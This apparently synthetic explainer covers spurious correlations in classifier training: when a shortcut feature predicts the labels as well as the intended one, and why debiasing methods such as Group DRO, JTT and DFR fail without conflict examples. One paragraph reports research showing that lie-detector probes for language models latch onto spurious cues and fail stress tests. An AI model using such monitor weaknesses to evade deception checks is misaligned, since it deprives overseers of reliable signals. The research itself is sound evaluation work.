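# Training models when a spurious feature predicts the labels as well as the intended one

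## The problem: two features that explain the labels equally well

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. The labels show which category each example belongs to, but not which property of the example determines its category. If two properties always occur together in the training examples, a model can rely on either one and score equally well. The difference appears later, on inputs that have only one of the properties. Machine learning researchers discuss this problem under names such as spurious correlation, shortcut learning and underspecification.

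Suppose a developer wants a classifier that separates passages of computer code from passages of ordinary prose. She collects a few thousand of each, but all the code comes with Spanish comments and explanations, while all the prose is in English. A model trained on this collection classifies every passage in it correctly. It may have learned to recognise code, or it may equally have learned to recognise Spanish, in which case it will classify a Spanish newspaper article as code.

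### The grid of features

Two yes-or-no features make a grid of four cells, and the developer's collection fills only two of them.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | in the training data, with the label "code" | not in the training data; correct label "code" |
| **Prose** | not in the training data; correct label "prose" | in the training data, with the label "prose" |

The intended feature, the property the developer wants the labels to record, is whether a passage is code. The spurious feature is the passage's language, which predicts the label in the training data but not where she will use the model. English code and Spanish prose are conflict examples, because the two features point to different labels for them. The training data contain no conflict examples, so a model can give either label to each of these two kinds of passage without making a training error. Four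 rules therefore fit the data perfectly. The first labels a passage "code" if it is code, the second if it is in Spanish, the third if it is both, and the fourth if it is either.

An average over test passages can blur the difference between these rules, so researchers usually score a model group by group, a group being one combination of label and spurious feature. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) writes a group as the pair $g=(y,a)$ of label $y$ and spurious attribute $a$, and defines the worst-group error of a classifier $f$ as

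$$\max_{g}\ \Pr[f(x)\neq y \mid g].$$

Worst-group accuracy is one minus this number. On a test set with equally many passages from each cell, the language rule averages 50% accuracy and each mixed rule averages 75%, but all of them have a worst-group accuracy of zero because each gets at least one cell entirely wrong. The code rule scores 100% on both measures.

Ordinary training takes no account of groups. It is a form of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which adjusts the model to minimise its average loss on the training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$, where the loss $\ell$ grows as a prediction gets worse. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the spurious attribute does not appear in this objective. A model will therefore favour the attribute if it tracks the label closely and is easier to learn than the intended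 feature. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to back-propagation, the procedure that turns prediction errors into changes to the model's weights. A feature enters the model because it lowered the loss, so two features that lower the loss equally are equally good candidates.

### "Spurious" is relative to a purpose

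Nothing in the data marks language as the spurious feature. Another developer, who wanted to tell Spanish from English, could have gathered the same passages and sorted them into the same two piles. For her, language is the intended feature and code the spurious one. A procedure that uses only the passages and the piles must produce the same result for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them.

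In statistics, a correlation is spurious if two quantities move together by chance or because of a common cause, rather than because one causes the other. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply that test. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed the literature and found four other grounds for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on unseen data, a human would not use it, or its use does harm. These grounds can conflict with the statistical one. The moon's phase drives both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so a statistician would call the link between brightness and tides spurious, yet Bell and Wang note that a model might predict tides from brightness fairly well. For the code classifier, the objection to language is that it fails on unseen data, and whether it does depends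 on where the developer uses the model. If the inputs are only Spanish code and English prose, classifying by language does not reduce accuracy.

Measuring how well each feature separates the labels does not reveal which one is intended. *FiLoRA* (2026) compares representations built only from core features (its term for intended ones) with those built only from spurious features. In several cases, the spurious features separated the labels at least as well as the core features did.

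### Three cases

How much help the training data can give depends on how well each feature predicts the label in them.

**The spurious feature is less predictive.** If the developer's collection had included some correctly labelled English code and Spanish prose, only the language rule would have made errors on those passages. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of land birds and waterbirds against land and water backgrounds, also contains examples that contradict the spurious rule. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives the sizes of its four training groups as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images. The background matches the bird in the two large groups, called the majority groups, but not in the two small ones, called the minority groups. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) measures how strongly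 the spurious attribute tracks the label by the majority groups' share of the training set, which is 95% for Waterbirds. A model can still learn to rely on the background, since the other 5% of images have little effect on an average over the training set, but those images are evidence for the intended rule and a training method can give them more weight.

**The spurious feature is more predictive.** *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) discusses a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, and they may have relied on information that isn't in the photograph. The model with the lowest possible error on such data has to use the ink, and training on more data from the same source only reinforces that. The paper calls failures of this type structural.

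The two features can be equally predictive in two ways. In a complete correlation, both the spurious feature and the intended feature match the label on every training example. The collection of Spanish code and English prose is an example, with a majority share of 100% and no minority groups. In a noisy tie, both features predict the label equally well but imperfectly. For example, if each matches the label on 90% of 1,000 passages, the errors are independent, and the two labels are equally common, then both features are right on 810 passages and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 180, where the label matches the code feature 90 times and the language feature 90 times. These conflict examples cancel out, so a model that outputs probabilities gets the lowest loss by using both features and assigning 50% to each label wherever they disagree.

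Some published definitions of a spurious feature exclude complete correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious only if, during training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. If the core feature determines every label, no other feature can add information. Ye and colleagues describe an attribute that occurs in more than one class, so a model relying on it makes mistakes in one of them. This excludes complete correlation too, because each value of the attribute then occurs in only one class. The noisy tie fits both definitions.

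### Why the training data cannot rank the rules

For a complete correlation, the argument runs as follows. Let $p$ be the distribution from which the training passages come.

1. The source $p$ produces only Spanish code and English prose. On every such passage the code rule and the language rule give the same output.
2. The loss on an example depends on the output and the label alone, so both rules have the same loss on each example, whichever loss function the developer picks.
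3. Their average loss on the training set is therefore the same, however large the set.
4. A held-out set, which the developer puts aside to test the model after training, also comes from $p$. The rules have the same loss there too.
5. Any procedure that compares the rules by their losses on samples from $p$ finds a tie.

The premise covers everything the source can produce, not only the training set sampled from it. If one passage in a thousand were a conflict example, a training set of 1,000 passages would contain none about 37% of the time, but a larger held-out set could still expose the language rule. If the source never produces a conflict example, no sample from it can expose the rule, however large.

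Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, state the point for any number of rules. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of rules that the model could represent and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected loss of rule $f$ on inputs from $p$. The ε-optimal set contains every rule whose loss is at most some small number ε:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

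When ε is small, any two members of this set make nearly identical predictions on inputs from $p$, so neither the training data nor held-out data from the same source can justify preferring one. The set can be large. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the training points lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants of a plane. A vertical line, a horizontal line, and a whole range of slanted lines between them all separate the two classes.

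In the noisy example of 1,000 passages, both single-feature rules have an error rate of 10%, so they belong to the near-optimal set only if ε is at least that large. The rules have the same average error but disagree on 18% of the training passages. Someone who inspected those passages would see the difference at once but could not tell from the labels which rule to prefer.

Underspecification means that several different rules fit the training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues apply the term to the whole training pipeline, which they call underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar expected loss on the training distribution. They tested pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and other chance elements of training. Held-out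 performance stayed the same, but the trained models behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses.

Both rules give the same loss, so which one the model learns may depend on the learner's built-in bias. The architecture, starting weights and optimiser make some features easier to learn than others, and experiments that pit pairs of features against each other suggest that this bias is predictable. But it is unrelated to the developer's purpose, so it favours the intended feature only by chance.

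Otherwise the developer has to supply further information, such as a statement of what the labels mean, a record of which passages came from which source, or a label for a conflict example. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case with cows on grass and camels on sand, where one labelled picture of a cow in the desert decides between a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background. Ruling out the mixed rules can take a second label. A labelled passage of English code rules out the language rule and the rule that requires both features, but the rule that accepts either feature remains possible until the developer also labels a passage of Spanish prose.

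### Where the problem occurs

The best-known example comes from chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on the image. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on a large public collection of X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors, and many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance), was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model was therefore weaker on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. Drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung images in the test set, so the correlation was strong but incomplete.

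The size of the effect varies with the model and the annotations. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) counted drains in 63% (1,692 of 2,665) of the collapsed-lung test images from the same collection. Their classifier, which used the frozen image encoder of a medical vision-language model, had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But another model had produced the annotations for healthy lungs, and of five images the researchers checked themselves, three labeled "no drain" contained one, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that newer models are safer.

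In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) selected training images so that drain and disease matched in 75% of cases. An ERM-trained model had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where the two matched and 0.226 where they conflicted. The second value is far below chance, so the model usually ranked healthy patients with a drain above sick patients without one, even though drain and disease conflicted in a quarter of its training images.

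Fel and colleagues made the correlation complete, with 576 X-rays showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 showing neither. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, against 56.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced groups. The balanced figure is also low, so the drain explains only part of the failure. Both figures are rough because each group had only 25 test patients. On a version of Waterbirds with the same complete correlation, ERM scored 51.6% in the worst group. A model that used only the background would have scored zero, so ERM had learned a mixture of the two features.

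Lie detectors for language models face the same difficulty. Many are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Training one requires statements that someone can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples are lacking. Developers often produce lies artificially instead, for instance by telling the model to lie in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The instruction then predicts the label as well as the falsehood does. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified this flaw in the training data of several earlier probes. They tested eight probes on three datasets in which truth conflicts with another feature, such as compliance with an instruction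 or the likelihood of the answer, and every probe failed on at least one dataset. Other features also correlate closely with truth, such as what most people believe.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards instead of labels. If the goal is in the same place in every training level, as the coin is in the video game CoinRun, the agent earns the same reward whether it has learned to head for the goal or for that place. The two behaviors look the same until someone moves the goal.

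## Recognising the case, and why standard methods fail in it

A developer who knows which feature is spurious can start by grouping the training examples by label and spurious feature and counting how many fall into each group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds benchmark by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of scenery. Its 4,795 training images fall into four such groups.

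| Group | Training images | Weight under group reweighting | Weight once the minority groups are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 26.1 | no images |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 85.6 | no images |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Other descriptions of the dataset assign the same four numbers to different groups. Lee and colleagues list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 184 waterbirds on land, but Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, state that the 56 images in the smallest group are waterbirds on land. The proportions also support the group names in the table, which put 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background. If the two largest groups were swapped, the shares would be 98% for waterbirds and 85% for landbirds.

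If both minority rows are empty, the correlation in the data is complete, but the source may still produce such images. If 4,555 randomly drawn images include no conflict examples, the developer can be 95% confident only that such examples make up less than about 0.07% of what the source produces (roughly three divided by the sample size).

Group counts can't identify a noisy tie because they show how often the label matches the spurious feature but not the intended one. A minority share of 25% could mean that the spurious feature is the weaker predictor, or that labelling errors have made the intended feature equally weak. To find out which, the developer needs to have someone record the intended feature for a sample of examples without seeing the labels, and then compare how often each feature matches the label.

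### When nobody knows the spurious feature

Metadata are the easiest place to look. The developer can tabulate the label against each recorded attribute, such as the hospital, scanner or annotator, and look for combinations that never occur. This can also expose unrecorded features that correlate with recorded ones. In Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue, an image's colour cast depends on the hospital that produced it, so a table of hospitals against diagnoses would show the risk of a colour shortcut.

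Another approach starts from a trained model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a heatmap of how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction, then clusters similar heatmaps. Each cluster should correspond to one way the model reaches a decision. In one test, they coloured half the images of the digit 0 red and left all other digits white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for images that the model classified by colour and one for those it classified by shape.

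The method did much worse on harder data. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand. For photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark of varying opacity, SpRAy placed 30 images in one of the minority groups, and only 20% of them belonged there. When the spurious feature was a person's gender, they obtained no usable groups.

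A complete correlation removes the contrast that the clustering depends on. If every landbird stands on land, there is no second group of landbirds with a different background. Someone looking at the heatmaps can still notice that the model attends to the trees, but they have to know that the label is meant to record the bird to recognise this as a mistake.

### Correlations that arise by chance

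A small dataset can contain a complete correlation that the source doesn't have. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a dataset with $n$ positive examples, $nk$ negative ones, and an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is present in each example with probability one half. The chance that it takes the same value in all the positives is

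$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^n = 2^{1-n},$$

where the factor of 2 covers "always present" and "always absent". With eight positives this is 1 in 128, and each additional positive halves it.

The formula covers only the positives. For a complete correlation, every negative must also have the opposite value, which lowers the probability to $2^{1-n(1+k)}$, or 1 in 32,768 for eight positives and eight negatives. But an image has many irrelevant properties. Among 10,000 independent ones, about 78 would be constant across the eight positives, and the chance that at least one would separate the two classes perfectly is roughly one in four.

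Negatives help less when the feature is rare. A copyright tag that happens to appear on all the positives may be missing from nearly all the negatives because few images have one. Delzer and Bender found something similar in their Camelyon17 data. A few images had a black bar across them, and by chance all of these showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the colour cast the researchers were looking for.

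Hackstein and Bender also tested how far extra negatives can help. They took 100 positive Camelyon17 images, made the hospital feature appear in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, and varied the number of negatives. Average accuracy across the four groups was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives. It rose as they added negatives, but fell at 30 negatives per positive, when the class imbalance began to interfere with training.

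### What the standard methods become without minority examples

Most standard methods for spurious correlations give more influence to the examples on which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. They differ mainly in how they find these examples.

**Group reweighting** multiplies each example's loss by $1/\hat p_g$, where $\hat p_g$ is the share of the training set in its group. The objective then becomes, up to a constant factor, the sum of the groups' average losses:

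$$\sum_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, so a rule based on the background has a high loss. Without the minority groups, the sum has only two terms, one for landbirds and one for waterbirds. This is ordinary training with the two classes balanced, and a rule based on either the bird or the background brings the loss to zero.

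Reweighting requires minority examples that someone has marked. Even then it can fail, because a large network can memorise a few heavily weighted images and classify everything else by background. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reports results on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. The smallest reweighted network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training image had errors above 60%. For large models, discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size worked much better than reweighting. This also fails if the smallest group is empty, because making the groups equal would discard every example.

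**Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO)** minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i).$$

Minimising the loss on the worst training group is equivalent to minimising it on the worst possible mixture of the groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that this objective needs strong regularisation to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, since a network with no training error has no worst group to improve. On Waterbirds, training with this objective gave a worst-group test accuracy of 76.9% with standard settings and 86.0% with early stopping. ERM scored 60.0% and 6.7% under the same conditions, so early stopping helped only in combination with the group objective.

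Without the minority groups, the only possible mixtures are of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so changing their proportions never separates a bird from its usual background. The maximum is then over two classes, and the background rule is as good a solution as the bird rule. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size, to give small groups more attention. This can't help an empty group because, although the term is infinite, the group has no loss to add it to.

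**Just Train Twice (JTT)** does without group labels on the training set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe the following procedure:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of steps.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Train a new model in which each example in $E$ counts $\lambda$ times:

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y).$$

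JTT assumes that the first model's errors reveal the minority groups. This often holds on the benchmarks, because a briefly trained model tends to learn the easy background rule and misclassify waterbirds on land. Across four datasets, Liu and colleagues found that JTT raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by an average of 16.2 percentage points, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO.

When the correlation is complete, the background rule makes no errors. If the first model has learned it fully, $E$ is empty and JTT is ERM run twice. If training stops earlier, $E$ may contain some images, but they are difficult for other reasons, perhaps because the bird is small or partly hidden. Each still shows a bird on its usual background, so counting it fifty times doesn't favour either rule.

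**Learning from Failure (LfF)** trains both models at the same time. In *Learning from Failure* (2020), one network is deliberately biased and the other concentrates on the examples that the biased one finds difficult. The biased network uses a generalised cross-entropy loss, $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual cross-entropy loss, this multiplies an example's effect on the weights by $p^q$, which is close to 1 for examples that the network already gets right and smaller for those it gets wrong. Difficult examples therefore do less to correct the network's early preferences than they would in ordinary training. The other network weights each example by

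$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the usual cross-entropy losses of the biased and the debiased network. Suppose $\ell_D$ is 0.5 everywhere. A landbird on land with $\ell_B=0.05$ then gets a weight of 0.09, and a waterbird on land with $\ell_B=3$ gets 0.86.

LfF works only if networks learn the spurious feature first. If the intended feature is easier to learn, the weights push the second network away from it. Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on simple features, often makes the spurious feature come first but doesn't guarantee it. Without minority groups, the order of learning hardly matters, because no image's background leads the biased network to the wrong label, so no image has a high $\ell_B$ for that reason. If the two networks have equal losses on every image, every weight is one half and training the second network is equivalent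 to ERM.

**Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The developer trains a network with ERM and keeps all of it except the last layer, which combines the earlier layers' features into a prediction. She replaces that layer with a logistic regression trained on a smaller set in which all groups are equally common. The idea is that ERM has already learned to represent both bird and background, and has merely given the background too much weight.

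*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the second set as one that the spurious feature doesn't affect. Nobody can assemble such a set from only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. DFR also depends on the intended feature reaching the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes earlier. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A complete correlation makes a network more likely to discard the intended feature, because a network that can classify every image by its background gains little from representing the bird.

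Developers usually also use minority examples for tuning. Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings with a validation set whose groups were labelled. Lee and colleagues reproduce scores for tuning on average accuracy instead. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy drops from 86.7% to 62.5%, and LfF's from 78.0% to 44.1%. A developer whose data has a complete correlation can't do either kind of tuning properly, because her validation set contains no conflict examples either.

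### Scores after removing the minority groups

Lee and colleagues tested this by deleting the minority groups from the training sets of several benchmarks. They call the resulting datasets Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC, where CC stands for "complete correlation". In one CelebA version, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the spurious feature is lipstick; in another, the label is attractiveness and the spurious feature is smiling. In MultiNLI, the label is whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. The test data still contained every group. Worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

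| | Waterbirds-CC | CelebA-CC (mouth, lipstick) | CelebA-CC (attractive, smiling) | MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| ERM | 7.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 22.8 |
| JTT | 26.5 | 51.2 | 59.8 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 39.8 |

On Waterbirds-CC, all three methods did worse than chance on their worst group. ERM got 93% of that group wrong, so it was relying almost entirely on the background there. Group DRO came close to 50%, but its result varied by about nine points between runs and was far below the 86% it reaches on the original dataset.

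JTT and Group DRO score above ERM in most columns. This can happen even if their objectives don't distinguish between the rules, because early stopping, regularisation and changed weights can all influence which rule a network learns when several fit the training data equally well. Such gains don't depend on which feature the developer intended, so there is no reason to expect them on another dataset. JTT scored 19 points above ERM on one version of CelebA and 6 points below it on the other.

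ERM's results vary just as much. ERM scored 7.0% here, but Fel and colleagues measured 51.6% on their own completely correlated version of Waterbirds. The same groups were missing in both, so the gap must come from differences in the networks, the training or the test, not the labels.

Lee and colleagues also used a dataset whose two features are easy to separate. Each MNIST-CIFAR image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks, and the intended feature is the vehicle. When the test images combined digits and vehicles freely, ERM, JTT and Group DRO reached no more than 50% accuracy. A method that trains several models to disagree on unlabelled target images, then picks one using a few labels, exceeded 75%. The standard methods did as well once the training data included enough of the missing combinations.

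DFR can use conflict examples that come from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues gave it between 4 and 128 labelled images from the target data, and it used them much more effectively than ERM used the same number of minority images added to its training set. DFR succeeded because the new labels supplied the information that the original data lacked.

### A handful of minority examples

Datasets commonly have very few minority examples, fewer than Waterbirds but more than the zero of a complete correlation. Delzer and Bender studied this situation with training sets of 800 images. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature matched the label 98% of the time, which left eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. They trained one network per dataset from random starting weights, then tried to correct it with DFR, Group DRO and three methods that rely on explanations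 of the model's decisions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when the methods had the true group labels. Squares is an artificial task in which the intended feature is the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.

| | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Smiling, with watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
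| Blond hair, with gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Camelyon17, with hospital | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |

DFR did badly partly because Delzer and Bender had to use a balanced set of only 32 images, eight per group, taken from the data that the network had already trained on. In most cases the network classified all 32 correctly before the correction began, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. They acknowledge that held-out images would probably have helped. On a medical dataset of ovarian follicles, whose smallest group had 93 training images, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%.

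Choosing between models was also unreliable. With two validation images in a minority group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image can change which version of a model the developer keeps. In some runs, a method did better with SpRAy's imperfect group labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to the tiny validation sets. Because each dataset had only one starting network, small differences in the table mean little.

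Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent of the five methods. It edits images until the model changes its prediction, then gets the correct label from a teacher. It reached 88.3% on Squares, and it is the only one of the five that Delzer and Bender consider applicable when the minority groups are empty. In their experiments, the teacher was a second model standing in for a human expert. This model had been trained on balanced data, so it could label the conflict examples that were missing.

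### The noisy tie

A noisy tie has many conflict examples, but it is hard to know how to interpret them. For example, the intended and spurious features might each match the label on 75% of examples, independently given the label.

| | Spurious feature matches the label | Spurious feature does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended feature matches the label** | 56.25% | 18.75% |
| **Intended feature does not match** | 18.75% | 6.25% |

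The intended feature is right and the spurious one wrong on 18.75% of all examples, and the reverse is true on another 18.75%. Swapping the names of the two features leaves the table unchanged, so it is impossible to tell which one is spurious by counting errors.

Balancing works if the developer names the spurious feature. Reweighting the data so that this feature matches the label half the time makes it useless as a predictor, while the intended feature still matches the label 75% of the time. Group DRO also favours the intended rule, because that rule is wrong on a quarter of each group and no other rule has a lower worst-group error. The spurious rule is wrong on every example in the minority groups. But if the developer names the wrong feature, both methods remove the intended one just as effectively.

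JTT has to infer the name from the first model's errors. If that model followed the spurious feature, its error set contains the 18.75% of examples on which only the intended feature is right and the 6.25% on which both are wrong. Giving these examples a weight of $\lambda$ has two effects:

- Where the features disagree, the evidence for the intended feature has weight $18.75\lambda$, against 18.75 for the spurious one. Any $\lambda$ above 1 favours the intended feature.
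- Where they agree, the evidence for the label they indicate has weight 56.25, against $6.25\lambda$. The final model keeps following them as long as $\lambda$ is below 9.

So for any $\lambda$ between 1 and 9, the final model learns the intended rule. If the first model had followed the intended feature, the same calculation would lead the final model to the spurious one. If the first model had used both features equally, its errors would fall evenly on the two sides, and the extra weight would favour neither feature. LfF has the same weakness because it also treats whatever the biased network learns first as spurious.

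### When the spurious feature predicts better

Researchers often study the opposite case with Colored MNIST, a family of datasets that add colour to handwritten digits. In the relevant version, the label is meant to record a digit's shape, but errors in the labels make colour the better predictor. For example, if shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85%, again independently given the label, then only shape is right on 11.25% of examples and only colour on 21.25%. ERM will therefore follow colour whenever the two disagree, much as the skin-cancer classifier relied on surgical ink.

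This case can be easier to correct than a tie, because colour's higher accuracy leads the first model to use it. That model's errors then identify the examples that favour shape. With the figures above, JTT turns the final model towards shape if $\lambda$ is between about 1.9 and 17. Balancing by colour also works, because it reduces colour's accuracy to 50% and leaves shape's at 75%. Invariant risk minimisation instead trains the model to use a feature whose relation to the label stays the same across environments.

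JTT still depends on the developer knowing that the more predictive feature is the spurious one. If she ran it with the same settings on digits whose shape matched the label 85% of the time and whose colour matched it 75% of the time, the first model would learn shape and the final model would learn colour.

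## Finding out which feature the model will learn

JTT and LfF both depend on which feature a network learns first. When the correlation is complete, that tendency also determines what ordinary training produces. A developer can measure it by training the model on the two cells she has, Spanish code and English prose, and then running it on passages from the two she lacks, Spanish prose and English code. She can write a few dozen such passages herself or generate them with a language model.

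### The conflict-cell test

When an intended and a spurious feature are always present or absent together in the training data, four rules fit the labels equally well: the label is positive when the intended feature is present, when the spurious one is, when at least one is, or when both are. These rules differ only on examples that have one feature without the other. A researcher should score the examples with only the intended feature separately from those with only the spurious feature, because each rule gives a different pair of answers for the two groups.

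| Rule the model has learned | Answer on English code | Answer on Spanish prose |
|---|---|---|
| Code | code | prose |
| Language | prose | code |
| Both features required | prose | prose |
| Either feature sufficient | code | code |

In the last two rows, the model gets one conflict cell right and the other wrong, so its average accuracy across the two is 50%, the same as random guessing. A model that gives every passage the same answer would also produce this pattern, so the developer should include new passages of Spanish code and English prose in the test. All four rules get both of these cells right, while a model that always gives the same answer gets one wrong.

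The model's confidence tells her more than its answers do. If it gives the label "code" a probability of $p$, the log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in units called nats. Zero means undecided, and 5 nats means odds of about 148 to 1. Suppose the log-odds are roughly a sum of three terms,

$$s = b + \alpha c + \beta l,$$

where $c$ is $+1$ for code and $-1$ for prose, $l$ is $+1$ for Spanish and $-1$ for English, and $b$ is a general lean towards the answer "code". Then $s$ is $b+\alpha-\beta$ on English code and $b-\alpha+\beta$ on Spanish prose. Half the difference between the two scores is $\alpha-\beta$, the amount by which code outweighs language. Half their sum is $b$.

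For example, a model might score $+1$ on English code and $+5$ on Spanish prose. It answers "code" both times, as if either feature were sufficient. But $\alpha-\beta$ is $-2$ and $b$ is 3, so language has more influence than code, and the lean hides this in the model's answers. Raising the decision threshold by 3 nats would make the model classify both conflict cells by language. A modest preference combined with a lean can therefore produce a split result, so the developer should look at the scores before concluding that the model has learned a mixed rule.

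Some data allow a similar test without complete conflict examples. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) shuffled one feature at random across the test examples and left everything else unchanged. If accuracy drops to 50%, the model depends entirely on that feature, and if the model's outputs don't change at all, it ignores the feature. In *Entangled by Design*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) divide the average change in a prediction after swapping the spurious feature by the average change after swapping the intended one. A ratio above 1 means that the spurious feature has more influence. They also prove that if a linear model receives the two features only as a single sum, the model's weight cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio can't be used to tell what the model learned.

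These tests cover only the features the developer thought to vary. Scimeca and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all matched the label. The networks classified the training combinations perfectly, but none of the three features fully accounted for this, which suggests that the networks also used something nobody had recorded.

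One training run isn't enough either, because random factors such as the starting weights can determine which rule the model learns. If five runs with different random seeds all follow language, the developer can be 95% confident only that at least 55% of such runs would do so. If twenty runs all follow language, the figure is 86%. She should also look at each run separately, because the average of some runs that follow code and others that follow language could look like one model that follows neither rule consistently.

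### Simplicity bias

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied what networks learn when several features predict the label, using images with controlled colours, shapes and textures. They found that training could increase a network's reliance on relevant features that were already partly decodable from the untrained network.

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone; fewer pieces make a simpler feature. A linear feature needs one threshold, with positive examples above it and negative ones below. In a 5-slab feature, the two classes occupy five alternating bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds. One of the datasets they built around this definition had 50 features, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab type, and each feature alone could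 predict every label correctly.

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the linear feature. Shuffling the other 49 features did not change their predictions. The same happened in a test with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the linear one. On MNIST-CIFAR, the dataset that joins digits to vehicles, four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

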